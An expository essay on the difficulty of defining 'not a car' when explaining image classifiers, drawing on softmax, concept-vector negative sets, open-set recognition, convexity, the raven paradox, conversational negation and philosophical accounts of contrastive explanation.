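# Why "not a car" is hard to define when explaining a classifier

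## What "not a car" can refer to

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose it labels a photograph "car" and somebody asks why. A good answer points to something in the picture, such as the four wheels, that is evidence for "car" and against something else. Wheels are evidence against a dog but not against a truck, which also has them. If the alternative is a screen of static, almost any solid outline would be as good evidence as a wheel.

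An explanation of the label "car" also explains why the label was not something else, but the question doesn't specify what else. People who explain classifiers have to choose the alternative. Some use the program's other labels, some use a collection of photographs to represent the absence of cars, and some use a single alternative, such as a truck. Different choices produce different explanations, some of which contradict one another.

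### A classifier with four classes

The example from here on is a neural network that classifies pictures as car, truck, bicycle or dog. A neural network is a program that passes a picture's pixel values through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. The numbers from the intermediate layers are the network's internal activations. The last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the classifier returns the class with the highest logit. For the photograph, the logits are 3 for car, 2 for truck, 0 for bicycle and −1 for dog, so the label is "car".

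The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every result positive, and then divides each result by the sum of all four, here 28.84.

| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 3 | 20.09 | 0.70 |
| truck | 2 | 7.39 | 0.26 |
| bicycle | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| dog | −1 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

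The softmax output of 0.70 is the probability that the photograph shows a car only if we assume that it shows one of the four known classes. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on classifiers that may encounter unfamiliar classes, writes this probability as p(y | x, y ∈ C), where x is the image, y is a class and C is the list of known classes. A photograph of a teapot would also get four probabilities that sum to one. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats this as a general trait of traditional classification, which forces every test image into one of the trained classes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) had already warned against taking softmax probabilities as a direct measure of confidence, although its experiments also found that the probabilities for unfamiliar and familiar pictures differ enough for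 a detector to pick out many of the unfamiliar ones.

In its simplest form, an explanation of a prediction is a list of facts about the input that account for the label. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, define it as a subset of the input's features with their values. This works for a table of data, where "engine power: high" can explain why a program rates a second-hand car as expensive, but it works badly for photographs, where the features are pixels that mean nothing individually. Explanations of image classifiers therefore often use concepts, which are properties that people have a word for, such as "striped", "has wheels" or "car" itself. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), one generally cannot read the presence of a concept directly from a network's activations. A researcher has to train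 a small detector on the activations, using pictures that show the concept and pictures that stand for its absence.

### A complement needs a domain

The most natural reading of "not a car" is the logical complement of "car", which is everything in a stated domain that is not a car. The complement is undefined if nobody states the domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) quotes Keenan and Faltz, who in 1985 described "not" as the complement function "in whatever set we are looking at".

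The problem is hardly noticeable with numbers because the domain is usually understood. *Formal Concept Analysis with Three Types of Negation* (Pan, 2026) uses the integers as an example. The complement of the positive integers is the non-positive integers (zero and below), so every integer is in one set or the other. Pan distinguishes this complement from an opposite such as "negative integer", which excludes the positive integers but leaves zero in neither set. Philosophers call "positive" and "non-positive" contradictories, and "positive" and "negative" contraries. "Car" and "truck" are also contraries, because nothing is both and many things are neither.

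For cars, however, several domains are equally reasonable. Among vehicles, the non-cars are trucks, bicycles, tractors, trams and so on, so a useful reason for "car" would have to be something like body size or cabin shape. Among photographs in general, the non-cars also include dogs, weddings and empty rooms, which have hardly any features in common. Having wheels then becomes a decent reason.

"Not a car" can also refer to every possible pixel array that doesn't show a car, which is a vastly larger set. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, with pixel values that take up 3,072 bytes per image. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256 to the power of 3,072 different arrays of that size, or roughly a 1 followed by 7,398 zeros. Almost all of them look like static. Any smooth edge would therefore distinguish a car from nearly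 everything else in this set, but it would distinguish a dog just as well.

A frame of static is "not a car" if the phrase merely denies that the frame shows a car, but arguably isn't if the phrase assigns the frame to some other kind of vehicle. This follows a distinction in Aristotle, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, took "not-white" to affirm a property of its subject. On his view, the number 7 is neither white nor not-white, because a number isn't the kind of thing that can be white, but the plain denial that 7 is white is still true.

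An image without a car still has to show something, which is a complication that numbers lack. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), which explains image classifiers through concepts and the relations between them, notes that "images cannot contain nothing". Where the concept of interest is absent, another concept or a group of pixels that may have no defined meaning fills the space. A picture can therefore show only a particular example of "not a car".

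When it is unclear whether something belongs to a concept, it is also unclear whether it belongs to the complement. One example in *Agile Deliberation* (2025), which concerns people who are still working out what their visual concept should cover, is a picture of cartoon dogs. It is unclear whether a cartoon counts as a dog, and so equally unclear whether it counts as a non-dog. In CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky avoids having to decide whether a pickup truck is a non-car by leaving pickups out. The class "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, and the class "truck" includes only big trucks.

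### The remaining classes and the negative set

The logical complement is too large to list or photograph, so people who explain classifiers usually use "not a car" to mean a smaller stand-in. One stand-in is the model's other classes. In the example classifier, these are truck, bicycle and dog, with a combined probability of 0.30, though how to weight them is a separate question. Another is a negative set, the examples an analyst chooses to represent the absence of a concept when training a detector for it.

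The analyst has a lot of freedom in choosing what counts as "not a car". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept vectors, a method that looks for a direction in a network's internal activations that separates examples of a concept from a negative set, and it suggests using random photos as the negative set. *α-TCAV* (2026) remarks that non-concept examples are typically easy to obtain, which is true if any non-example will do. The people who built their own classifiers in *Agile Modeling* (2023) described their negatives in short phrases, many of which name near misses. For the concept "gourmet tuna", they listed "canned tuna, tuna sandwich, tuna fish, tuna fishing". A detector of gourmet tuna could get by on recognising food if it were trained against random photos, but not if it were trained against tuna sandwiches.

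A negative set can even contain the concept. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) defines negative examples as those that do not contain the concept. But *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* draws random examples uniformly from the training set, and exactly a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images are automobiles. A set of 1,000 "non-automobiles" drawn that way would include about 100 automobiles.

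The three meanings of "not a car" differ for a photograph of a tractor. A tractor is not a car, so it belongs to the logical complement, whether the domain is vehicles or photographs. It belongs to none of the remaining classes, which are truck, bicycle and dog. The classifier must still divide its probability among its four labels, so any probability it does not assign to "car" goes to "truck", "bicycle" or "dog", all of which are also wrong.

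Whether the tractor is in the negative set depends on who collected the set. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) set out to train a CIFAR-10 classifier that could also recognise when a picture showed none of its ten classes. It added a "dustbin" class and filled it with 30,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with a hundred classes. To reduce overlap with the original ten, it first removed five groups of CIFAR-100 classes, including both groups of vehicles, the second of which contained the tractors. CIFAR-10 has no tractor class either, so tractors were neither a known class nor among the negatives for this classifier, even though a tractor is clearly not a car.

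Removing the vehicle groups was sensible, since they also contain pickup trucks and buses, which a network might reasonably confuse with automobiles or trucks. The dustbin also had to represent the absence of all ten classes, not just of cars. But the remaining negatives included apples, wardrobes and clouds and left out the other vehicles, which a person asking "why a car?" is most likely to have in mind as alternatives.

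The dustbin belongs to the wider field of open-set recognition, which tries to make classifiers detect pictures from outside their list of classes. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) describes OpenMax, a method that adjusts the scores of the known classes and computes an additional one for "unknown". *Open Horizons* (2025) instead uses a separate score for how unfamiliar the picture is. If that score is above a threshold, the answer is "unknown"; otherwise, it is the class with the highest logit. Both methods allow the classifier to label the tractor "unknown", but they don't give it a fixed complement of "car", because the experimenter still decides which classes are unknown. *Open Horizons* treats six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and the rest as unknown, so a photograph of a truck could belong to a known class in one experiment and to "unknown" in the next, even though it is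 a non-car in both.

### Three senses of "coherent"

A badly chosen complement can make explanations incoherent, but researchers use that word for properties that have little to do with each other.

Category coherence is how well the members of a category belong together through shared features or a common explanation. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2024), in *Conceptual Coherence*, cite strong evidence that people find natural concepts such as "cat" more coherent than improvised ones such as "things to save from a fire". Psychologists call the question of what holds a category together "the coherence problem".

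Joint coherence means that no possible input fits explanations for two different classes. Amgoud and colleagues state it as an axiom for explanation methods and call it "Coherence".

Negation consistency is the property that the probabilities a model gives to a statement and to its negation sum to one.

A bad complement can weaken any of these properties without affecting the others. If "not a car" means truck, bicycle and dog together, its category coherence is very low. Its negation consistency is still perfect, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, but only because softmax makes the four class probabilities sum to one.

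Joint coherence can fail even when no probabilities are involved. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives an example in which a classifier sorts second-hand cars into expensive and not expensive, and a method explains its decisions using a sample of four cars. Every car in the sample with a powerful engine is expensive, so "high power" explains why a car is classified as expensive. The only red car is not expensive, so "red" explains why a car is classified as not expensive. A powerful red car, if such a car can exist, fits both explanations. The sample contained no such car, and the method had only those four cars to represent the alternatives.

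In a test of negation consistency, a model might be asked separately whether the tractor picture shows a car and whether it shows a truck, a bicycle or a dog. The correct answer to both questions is no. Anyone who treats the second question as the negation of the first will find that the two probabilities sum to nearly zero rather than one, and may blame the model when the fault is in the choice of complement.

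Models also fail this test when "not X" has a fixed meaning. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, so "not X" and "one of the other two" mean the same thing. The researchers asked about X, about "not X" and about the other two. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, gave probabilities for X and "not X" whose sum differed from one by 0.293 on average, when the researchers took them from the first token of its answer. It rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, the average difference was 0.064. The two wordings of the complement also got different probabilities, 0.060 apart on average for Jev and 0.106 for Qwen. The researchers tried only one phrasing of each, so part of that gap may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

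## Why the things that are not cars do not form a category

When Li and colleagues ruled out one of three possible labels for a text, "not X" meant one of the other two. Ruling out "car" for a photograph, however, leaves trams, weddings, empty rooms and static. These are not one kind of thing, even though we can call them all "non-cars".

In the *Statesman*, Plato objects to treating everything outside a category as a category of its own. A visitor from Elea and a young man are trying to define statesmanship by repeatedly dividing a class in two and keeping one half. When they reach the care of herds, the young man divides animals into humans and beasts. The visitor compares this to the Greek habit of dividing mankind into Greeks and "barbarians". The barbarians are countless peoples with "no relation in blood or language to one another" (Perseus translation), and the Greeks take them for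 one species only because they share one name. He says it would be just as strange to separate the number ten thousand from all other numbers and treat the rest as one class.

Benjamin Jowett's introduction to Plato's *Statesman*, at Project Gutenberg, mentions the visitor's joke that a crane, if it could speak, would divide the animals into cranes and everything else, including humans. Any category leaves out a similar mix of things. In the example classifier, dogs are both non-cars and non-trucks, and we learn almost nothing about dogs from either fact.

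The visitor expects each part of a division to match a Form, as Delle Donne explains in *Tackling conventions* (2021). In Plato's philosophy, a Form is a real nature that exists whether or not anybody has a word for it. Anyone who doesn't believe in Forms needs another way to test whether a kind is genuine, and one such test came from a puzzle about ravens.

### Whether a green leaf can show that ravens are black

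The philosopher Carl Hempel published the puzzle in 1945, in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation*. It starts from the ordinary idea that a black raven is some evidence for "all ravens are black" and, more generally, that a thing that is both F and G is evidence for "all F are G".

"All ravens are black" and "All non-black things are non-ravens" are logically equivalent, because each rules out only ravens that aren't black. A green leaf is neither black nor a raven, so by the rule above it is evidence for the second sentence. Hempel also held that whatever confirms a sentence confirms every sentence equivalent to it, so the leaf is also evidence that all ravens are black. By the same steps, a teapot is evidence that all cars have wheels, because it has no wheels and is not a car.

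Hempel accepted this conclusion and, as *The Paradox of Confirmation* (2006) explains, blamed its strangeness on the background knowledge that people tacitly add to the evidence. If I already know that an object is a leaf, I can't learn anything about ravens from its colour. If I know nothing about the object in advance, it might turn out to be a white raven. When it doesn't, the claim about ravens has passed a small test.

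In "Natural Kinds", Quine (1969) rejected the argument at an earlier step. He used Nelson Goodman's term "projectible" for predicates that are fit for induction, that is, for drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. "Green" is projectible, but Goodman's invented predicate "grue" is not. "Grue" applies to things that we examine before a certain date and find green, and to blue things that we don't examine before then. All the emeralds examined before the date are grue as well as green, but nobody should conclude that the remaining emeralds are grue, and therefore blue.

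Quine concluded from the raven paradox that a predicate can be projectible even when its complement isn't. He counted "raven" and "black" as projectible, but not "non-raven" or "non-black". A green leaf therefore doesn't support "all non-black things are non-ravens", so it doesn't support the equivalent sentence "all ravens are black" either. A black raven supports both sentences, because they make the same claim.

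Hempel and Quine disagree about whether the leaf is slight evidence or none, but for most purposes the difference is tiny. *Resolving Hempel's Raven Paradox* (Leavitt, 1997) illustrates this with an imaginary population of two ravens and 98 non-black birds. An investigator can prove that all the ravens are black by checking both ravens or by checking that none of the 98 non-black birds is a raven. One black raven is therefore half of the necessary evidence, while one non-black non-raven is a ninety-eighth of it. If the population included all physical objects, each leaf would contribute practically nothing.

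The advantage can go the other way in a small domain. Suppose a garage holds 40 cars and only three vehicles of any kind that run on petrol. The quickest way to find out whether all the cars are electric is to check whether any of the three petrol vehicles is a car. But this works because someone can check all three, and the result gives no grounds for expecting anything about the next garage, whereas a projectible predicate would.

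A random sample of non-cars supports predictions about the collection it came from, but not about non-cars in general. If 300 of 1,000 non-cars drawn at random from a photo collection are dogs, then about 30% of the other non-cars in that collection are probably dogs too. A collection from a harbour would have a different proportion of dogs, whereas cars have wheels in both collections.

### Similarity is not enough

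Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that similarity does not fully explain why things form a category, because any two things are similar in endless ways. Plums and lawnmowers, in their example, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001 kilograms, and both lack good hearing. Any two things also differ in endless ways. By this argument, the simpler explanation a psychologist might expect, that cars resemble one another and non-cars don't, is incomplete.

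Non-cars share an unlimited number of properties. For example, none of them is a hatchback, a convertible, or a four-door taxi. If coherence depended only on the number of shared features, "non-car" would be an excellent category. To avoid this result, we have to say which features count and how much, and we can't determine that from similarity alone. Medin and Wattenmaker suggested in 1987 that things may even seem similar because they already belong to a coherent category, rather than the reverse.

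Murphy and Medin argued that people's theories hold a category together. They used "theory" loosely, for any set of beliefs that explains why things are as they are. One of their examples is a party guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. Observers may conclude that he is drunk because that would explain his behaviour, although hardly anyone's mental list of the features of drunk people includes "jumps into pools in clothes".

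Cars fit this account well. Wheels, seats, an engine and a windscreen go together because the purpose of a car is to carry people along roads. Someone who knows this can guess at features that a photograph doesn't show and recognise a car standing on bricks without its wheels. No comparable belief covers non-cars, because the reason something isn't a car differs from case to case. A tram isn't a car because it runs on rails, and a wedding isn't a car because it is an event.

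This makes non-cars even less of a category than the improvised ones that Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors contrast with natural categories. A cat and a passport have little in common, but people can group them for a purpose, as things to save from a fire. Occasionally, a purpose also gives people a reason to group non-cars. A ferry company might sell one ticket for cars and another for everything else, but that groups only the non-cars that people bring onto ferries.

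In a stated domain, "car" and "non-car" share the same boundaries, so membership in one can be exactly as clear as membership in the other. But the category "non-car" gives us no basis for inferring one feature of a member from another.

### Two non-cars with a car between them

In his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors treats things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as size, weight or hue, so that similar things lie close together. He proposes that natural properties correspond to convex regions of the space, and that natural concepts combine convex regions from several spaces.

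A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the region. In symbols, whenever x and y are in the region, so is tx + (1 − t)y for every t between 0 and 1, with t = 1/2 giving the midpoint. A disc is convex, but a ring isn't, because the line between two opposite points of the ring passes through the hole.

Convexity makes a concept easier to learn, because a child who knows that two things are cars can assume that anything between them is a car too. Convexity also fits the idea that people classify things by comparing them with typical examples, or prototypes. If every point belongs to the nearest prototype, measured by ordinary straight-line distance, the resulting regions are convex.

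The set of non-cars is not convex, even with two simple dimensions. Suppose that cars are vehicles between 3 and 5.5 metres long that weigh between 0.7 and 3 tonnes, which is a rectangle and therefore convex. A motorcycle 2.2 metres long that weighs 0.2 tonnes and a truck 6.6 metres long that weighs 3.4 tonnes are both outside it. Their midpoint, at 4.4 metres and 1.8 tonnes, is an ordinary car, so averaging them does not produce a typical non-car.

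Any car in the space is the midpoint between two points equally far from it in opposite directions. If the region of cars has a limited extent, and the domain extends past it on both sides, both points will be outside the region once they are far enough from the car. The set of points that are not cars is therefore never convex, because it contains both points but not the car midway between them.

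The example classifier has the same problem in the space of its logits. It labels a picture "car" when the logit for car is higher than each of the other three. These are three conditions that must all hold, and the points that meet them form a convex region. A non-car only has to fail one of them, and two non-cars can fail different ones:

| | Car | Truck | Bicycle | Dog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
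| Picture A | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | truck |
| Picture B | 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 | bicycle |
| Midpoint | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | car |

(There may be no actual photograph with the midpoint's logits, but the classifier would label it "car" if there were.)

One important exception is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. It is the set of points x for which w·x is at least b, where w is a list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the point's coordinates, and b is a threshold. The complement is the set of points for which w·x is less than b. If two points have sums below b, every point between them does too, so the complement is also convex. Half-spaces are essentially the only exception, because if a region and its complement are both convex and neither is empty, a flat boundary separates them.

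A linear detector, such as the kind that produces a concept vector, divides a network's activations into "car" and "not car". Reversing the signs of the weights and the threshold turns a car detector into a non-car detector that is just as simple and accurate. The detector's geometry doesn't reflect the fact that cars have a lot in common and non-cars don't.

A successful linear detector does not show that non-cars form a natural category. In the vehicle example, no straight line can separate the car from both the motorcycle and the truck, because the car is exactly between them. But we could replace length and weight with a single number, the distance from the size of a typical car. Cars would then have low values and non-cars high ones, and both sets would be convex. The motorcycle and the truck would have almost the same value, although they differ from a car in opposite directions. A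 neural network's layers can rearrange pictures in a similar way, so if "not car" is convex in its activations, that may only mean that the network has learned to pick out cars.

### What people understand by "not a dog"

People seem to handle negation well in conversation. If somebody points at an animal and says it isn't a dog, listeners don't consider screwdrivers. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) call this "conversational negation" in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*. On their account, the speaker both excludes dogs and suggests alternatives, some much more plausible than others. A wolf is a more plausible alternative to a dog than a tarantula is, and a tarantula is more plausible than a conference call.

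To measure this, they made 2,649 pairs by matching 50 nouns with possible alternatives, drawn from several sources including a dictionary-like database, word-association norms and random matching. They put each pair into two sentences. For dog and wolf, these would be "This is not a dog, it is a wolf" and "There is no dog here, but there is a wolf". At least ten people rated, from 1 to 5, how plausible it was that someone would say each sentence in ordinary life. After discarding pairs of identical words and pairs on which raters disagreed too much, the researchers had 1,231 pairs for the first sentence and 1,203 for the second.

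Unrelated nouns had a median rating of 1.2 in both sentences. The highest ratings went mainly to closely related pairs, such as lizard and iguana or trumpet and saxophone. Alternatives that the researchers chose because they occur in similar contexts had medians of 4.1 and 4.3.

The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from similarity alone. They represented each noun as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in about 2.8 billion words of text. They measured the similarity of two nouns by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. On pairs set aside for testing, the cosine had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating for the "This is not" sentences and 0.89 for the "There is no" sentences. The researchers also rated the same pairs themselves, and their ratings had only slightly higher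 correlations with the public's, at 0.885 and 0.928.

These results are impressive for such a crude measure, but the test was easier than it might have been. Discarding the inconsistent pairs removed many of the middling cases, and a third of the remaining "This is not" pairs were unrelated nouns that almost everyone rated near the bottom. Similarity also predicted ratings within most of the other groups of pairs, so it did more than detect unrelated nouns. However, the data contained few synonyms, which Kruszewski and colleagues expect to cause trouble. A good alternative has to be similar to the thing denied but still be something else. "Automobile" and "car" are about as similar as two nouns can be, yet "This is not an automobile, it is a car" makes no sense.

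The wording also affected which alternatives seemed plausible. Ratings for the two wordings agreed closely overall, but truck and tractor were among the pairs with the largest gaps. People found "There is no truck here, but there is a tractor" much more plausible than "This is not a truck, it is a tractor". The general pattern may arise because the first wording suits things likely to turn up in the same situation as a truck, while the second suits things people might mistake for one.

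Context can override similarity. In an eye test with pictures of boys and submarines, "this is not a boy" suggests a submarine. *Composing Conversational Negation* (2021) makes the same point with "This is not a hamster; this is a planet", which might be reasonable in a film about hamster-sized planets. Negated sentences, like why-questions, are also ambiguous about which part varies. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* points out that if Rachel did not bake the bread, perhaps someone else baked it, or Rachel baked a cake, or she merely cut the bread.

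It is less clear whether people think of alternatives without being prompted. In *Activation levels of plausible alternatives in conversational negation*, Capuano, Sorg and Kaup (2023) had German speakers read sentences such as "There is no apple" or "There is an apple" and then decide as fast as possible whether a string of letters was a word. If negation brings alternatives to mind, it should help people recognise "pear" more than "seed", which is related to apples but isn't a replacement for one. With 240 usable participants, the difference was in the expected direction but narrowly missed statistical significance. In a further experiment, the effect depended on how good the alternative was. The result was firmer in an earlier study by Capuano and others, which asked people to complete sentences. In three of four sentence types, people chose words closer to the original noun after a negative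 sentence than after an affirmative one.

Speakers treat "not a dog" as a fairly coherent set, but its members belong together because they are like dogs. By the same reasoning, "not a car" in conversation means something like "a thing you might have taken for a car", which includes a van but not a wedding. The set is usable because it leaves out nearly all of the things that are logically not cars, a group to which vans and weddings belong equally.

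### Complements that do form a category

Some complements do form good categories. The numbers that are not even are the odd numbers, and an organism that isn't alive is dead. Plato's visitor recommends dividing numbers into odd and even, and mankind into male and female. Quine makes a similar exception for complements taken within a kind. "Non-male human" can be as fit for induction as "male human", even though "non-male" on its own would also apply to bricks.

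Capuano and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read that a door was or was not closed and then named a picture of a door. When the picture appeared 1.5 seconds after "The door is not closed", people showed an advantage in naming an open door, but at half that delay the advantage had not yet appeared. People could work out what the negation implied because a door that is not closed can only be open, whereas "This is not a dog" does not leave a single alternative.

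These complements share a narrow domain with few alternatives left in it. "Not alive" means "dead" only among things that can live; a stone is neither alive nor dead. "Not even" means "odd" only among whole numbers. Odd numbers also have a positive description, which is that dividing them by two leaves a remainder of one. Because they share this property, we can draw general conclusions about them, such as that the sum of any two is even.

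The regularity disappears when the negation leaves two alternatives instead of one. A whole number that isn't a multiple of three can have a remainder of one or two when divided by three. The sum of two such numbers may be a multiple of three (1 + 2) or not (1 + 1). Other regularities survive, such as the fact that the product of two such numbers is never a multiple of three, but "not a multiple of three" is already less informative than "odd".

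Odd and even numbers also show a limit of the convexity test. Both are good categories for arithmetic, but neither is convex on the ordinary number line. For example, the midpoint of the odd numbers 3 and 5 is 4, which is even. If we place numbers by their remainder after division by 2 instead of their size, each category becomes a single point, which is convex. The test therefore works only if we choose dimensions that suit the categories, and size doesn't suit odd and even numbers.

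A narrow domain isn't enough to make the alternatives a category. Plato's division of ten thousand from every other number uses the same domain as odd and even, yet it leaves infinitely many alternatives with hardly anything in common. Having few alternatives isn't enough either. Ruling out "car" leaves the example classifier with only three, but they don't form a category because one of them is a dog. Distinguishing only cars from trucks would be much closer to dividing numbers into odd and even. "Not a car" would then mean "truck", as long as every photograph showed one or the other.

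## What a why-question is contrasted with

If every photograph showed either a car or a truck, "Why is this a car?" could only mean "Why is this a car rather than a truck?" Most why-questions have more possible alternatives, and people seldom say which ones they have in mind, so the person answering has to guess and sometimes guesses wrong.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel gave a well-known example in *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. That explains why he robs banks rather than, say, grocery shops. But the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading an honest life, and plenty of honest people also know where the money is. (Sutton was a real robber, but according to The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Sutton, Willie*, he denied ever having said this.)

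Philosophers write these questions in the form "Why P rather than Q?" and call Q the foil. Sutton and the priest have the same P in mind but different foils, so their questions need different answers.

### The parts of a why-question

Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He argues that people can use the same words to ask different why-questions, which differ in their topic, contrast class or relevance relation. The topic is the statement the asker takes to be true and wants a reason for. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation determines what kind of fact can count as a reason.

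One of his examples is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The contrast class might contain the other fruits in the garden, or the other things Adam could have done with the apple, such as giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was giving the apple back, but not if it was eating a pear, which would also have satisfied his hunger.

The relevance relation can vary while the contrast stays the same. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The son is being cheeky if his father wanted to know whether the family was expecting visitors, but he has given the right answer if they are rewiring the house and his father fears a short circuit. Someone who asks why the example classifier chose "car" rather than "truck" may likewise want to know about the photograph,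 or about the pictures the network was trained on.

On van Fraassen's account, a person who answers "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A" claims that P is true, that the other members of the contrast class X are false, that A is true, and that A is a relevant reason. Because the other members must be false, not every alternative can go into a contrast class. For example, nobody can explain why a photograph shows a car rather than a vehicle, because it shows both.

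### Smith, Jones and the country club

A good answer also has to favour the topic over the other members of the contrast class, and it is hard to say exactly what that means. Philosophers often test their proposals on paresis, a disease that develops in a few people with untreated syphilis and in nobody else. In one example, Smith has paresis after untreated syphilis, while Jones, who never had syphilis, doesn't have paresis.

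In van Fraassen's version, a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has the disease. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if somebody asks why the same man has it just after a discussion of his country club, where every member has a history of untreated syphilis, van Fraassen holds that the question has no answer.

He considers a test proposed by Bengt Hansson, in which A is a good answer if it makes P more probable than the average member of the contrast class. To see how this works, suppose that 5% of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis. (The figure is invented for the arithmetic.) The answer "Smith had untreated syphilis", together with the medical histories of the people he is compared with, then gives these results:

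| Smith has paresis rather than ... | Probability of Smith's paresis | Average over the contrast class | Good answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, who never had syphilis | 0.05 | 0.025 | yes |
| any other club member, all of whom had syphilis | 0.05 | 0.05 | no |
| Smith not having it | 0.05 | 0.50 | no |

In the bottom row, the foil is the complement of the outcome, which covers every possible state of Smith's health without paresis. By this test, syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, but not why Smith has paresis rather than not having it, because someone who knew only that he had syphilis would have expected him not to get paresis.

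Hansson's test is too easy to pass, as van Fraassen shows with the common cold. Nearly everyone with a cold who takes vitamin C recovers, so "he took vitamin C" passes as an explanation of why a patient recovered, even if the vitamin has no effect. The test has the same problem with the example classifier, which gives "car" a probability of 0.70, while the average over its four labels is always 0.25. An irrelevant fact, such as the photographer's birthday, doesn't change either number, so it passes too.

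The test's rejections are also open to dispute. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) holds that syphilis is a good explanation of Smith's paresis even when the alternative is that he doesn't have paresis. This view has some merit, since he couldn't have developed paresis without syphilis. But syphilis doesn't explain why he was one of the few people with syphilis who develop paresis, and we don't need to know that to understand the difference between him and Jones.

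### Whether a contrast is just two explanations

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrasts need no special theory, because "P rather than Q" amounts to "P and not-Q". On his view, we explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away by explaining why he ate it and why he didn't throw it away.

In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton criticises a closely related view that he calls the exclusion model. On this model, we explain why P happened and then point out that P ruled out Q. This can't explain the difference between Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness didn't protect Jones.

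The model also fails when P and Q do exclude each other. Suppose that Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs especially well. That may explain why he beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams if Williams is a high-altitude specialist too. Yet Johnson's victory excluded both of theirs. If exclusion were enough, anything that explained his win relative to one rival would explain it relative to the other. Similarly, the example classifier returns only one label, so "car" excludes both "dog" and "truck", but the wheels don't necessarily explain both contrasts.

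Lipton also argues that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone, an argument Gijsbers quotes and defends. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he chose *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. So explaining a contrast doesn't always include explaining the fact.

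John Carroll, who shares Temple's view, replied that Lipton's preference for contemporary plays does explain why he went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this strange, because a preference only ranks the options. A man who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more also prefers contemporary plays, and that preference wouldn't explain why he went to the theatre at all.

Temple's defenders could instead say that "rather than *Candide*" lets us assume that Lipton went to one of the two plays. This seems right, but Gijsbers argues that it means giving up the theory's main idea. Once we assume that he saw one play or the other, whatever explains why he saw *Jumpers* also explains why he didn't see *Candide*. That leaves only one thing to explain, so there is no need for "and".

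### What made the difference

David Lewis proposed in 1986 that to explain why P rather than Q, we should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this, because it wouldn't have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to be among friends doesn't explain it, because he had good friends in both places.

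Lipton accepts that this is better than the exclusion model but thinks it allows too many explanations. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice, but it would still meet Lewis's condition, since an invitation from Monash is never a cause of going to Oxford. Requiring a different type of cause doesn't help. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so the revised rule would exclude the Monash invitation even when it was the only one.

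Lipton's own proposal resembles John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which is to look for the cause of an effect by comparing a case where it occurs with a similar case where it doesn't. Lipton suggests that we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Smith's syphilis satisfies this difference condition if Jones didn't have syphilis, but not if he did. The invitation from Monash satisfies it if there was no invitation from Oxford.

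He admits that "corresponding" needs a better definition. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford. The condition is also hard to apply when there is only one case. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer whose temperature stayed the same.

Both situations occur with the example classifier. If it labels one photograph "car" and another "truck", we can compare the two pictures and perhaps find a cargo bed in only one of them. If someone asks why it labelled a single photograph "car" rather than "truck", there is no truck picture to inspect, so we have to imagine what a picture labelled "truck" would have been like.

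Gijsbers thinks these situations are too different to treat as the same kind of contrast. Smith and Jones could both have had paresis, so he splits the question about them in two, asking why Smith got it rather than not getting it, and why Jones didn't get it rather than getting it. We answer both with the same generalisation about syphilis. But Adam couldn't both eat the apple and throw it away, so one explanation is enough.

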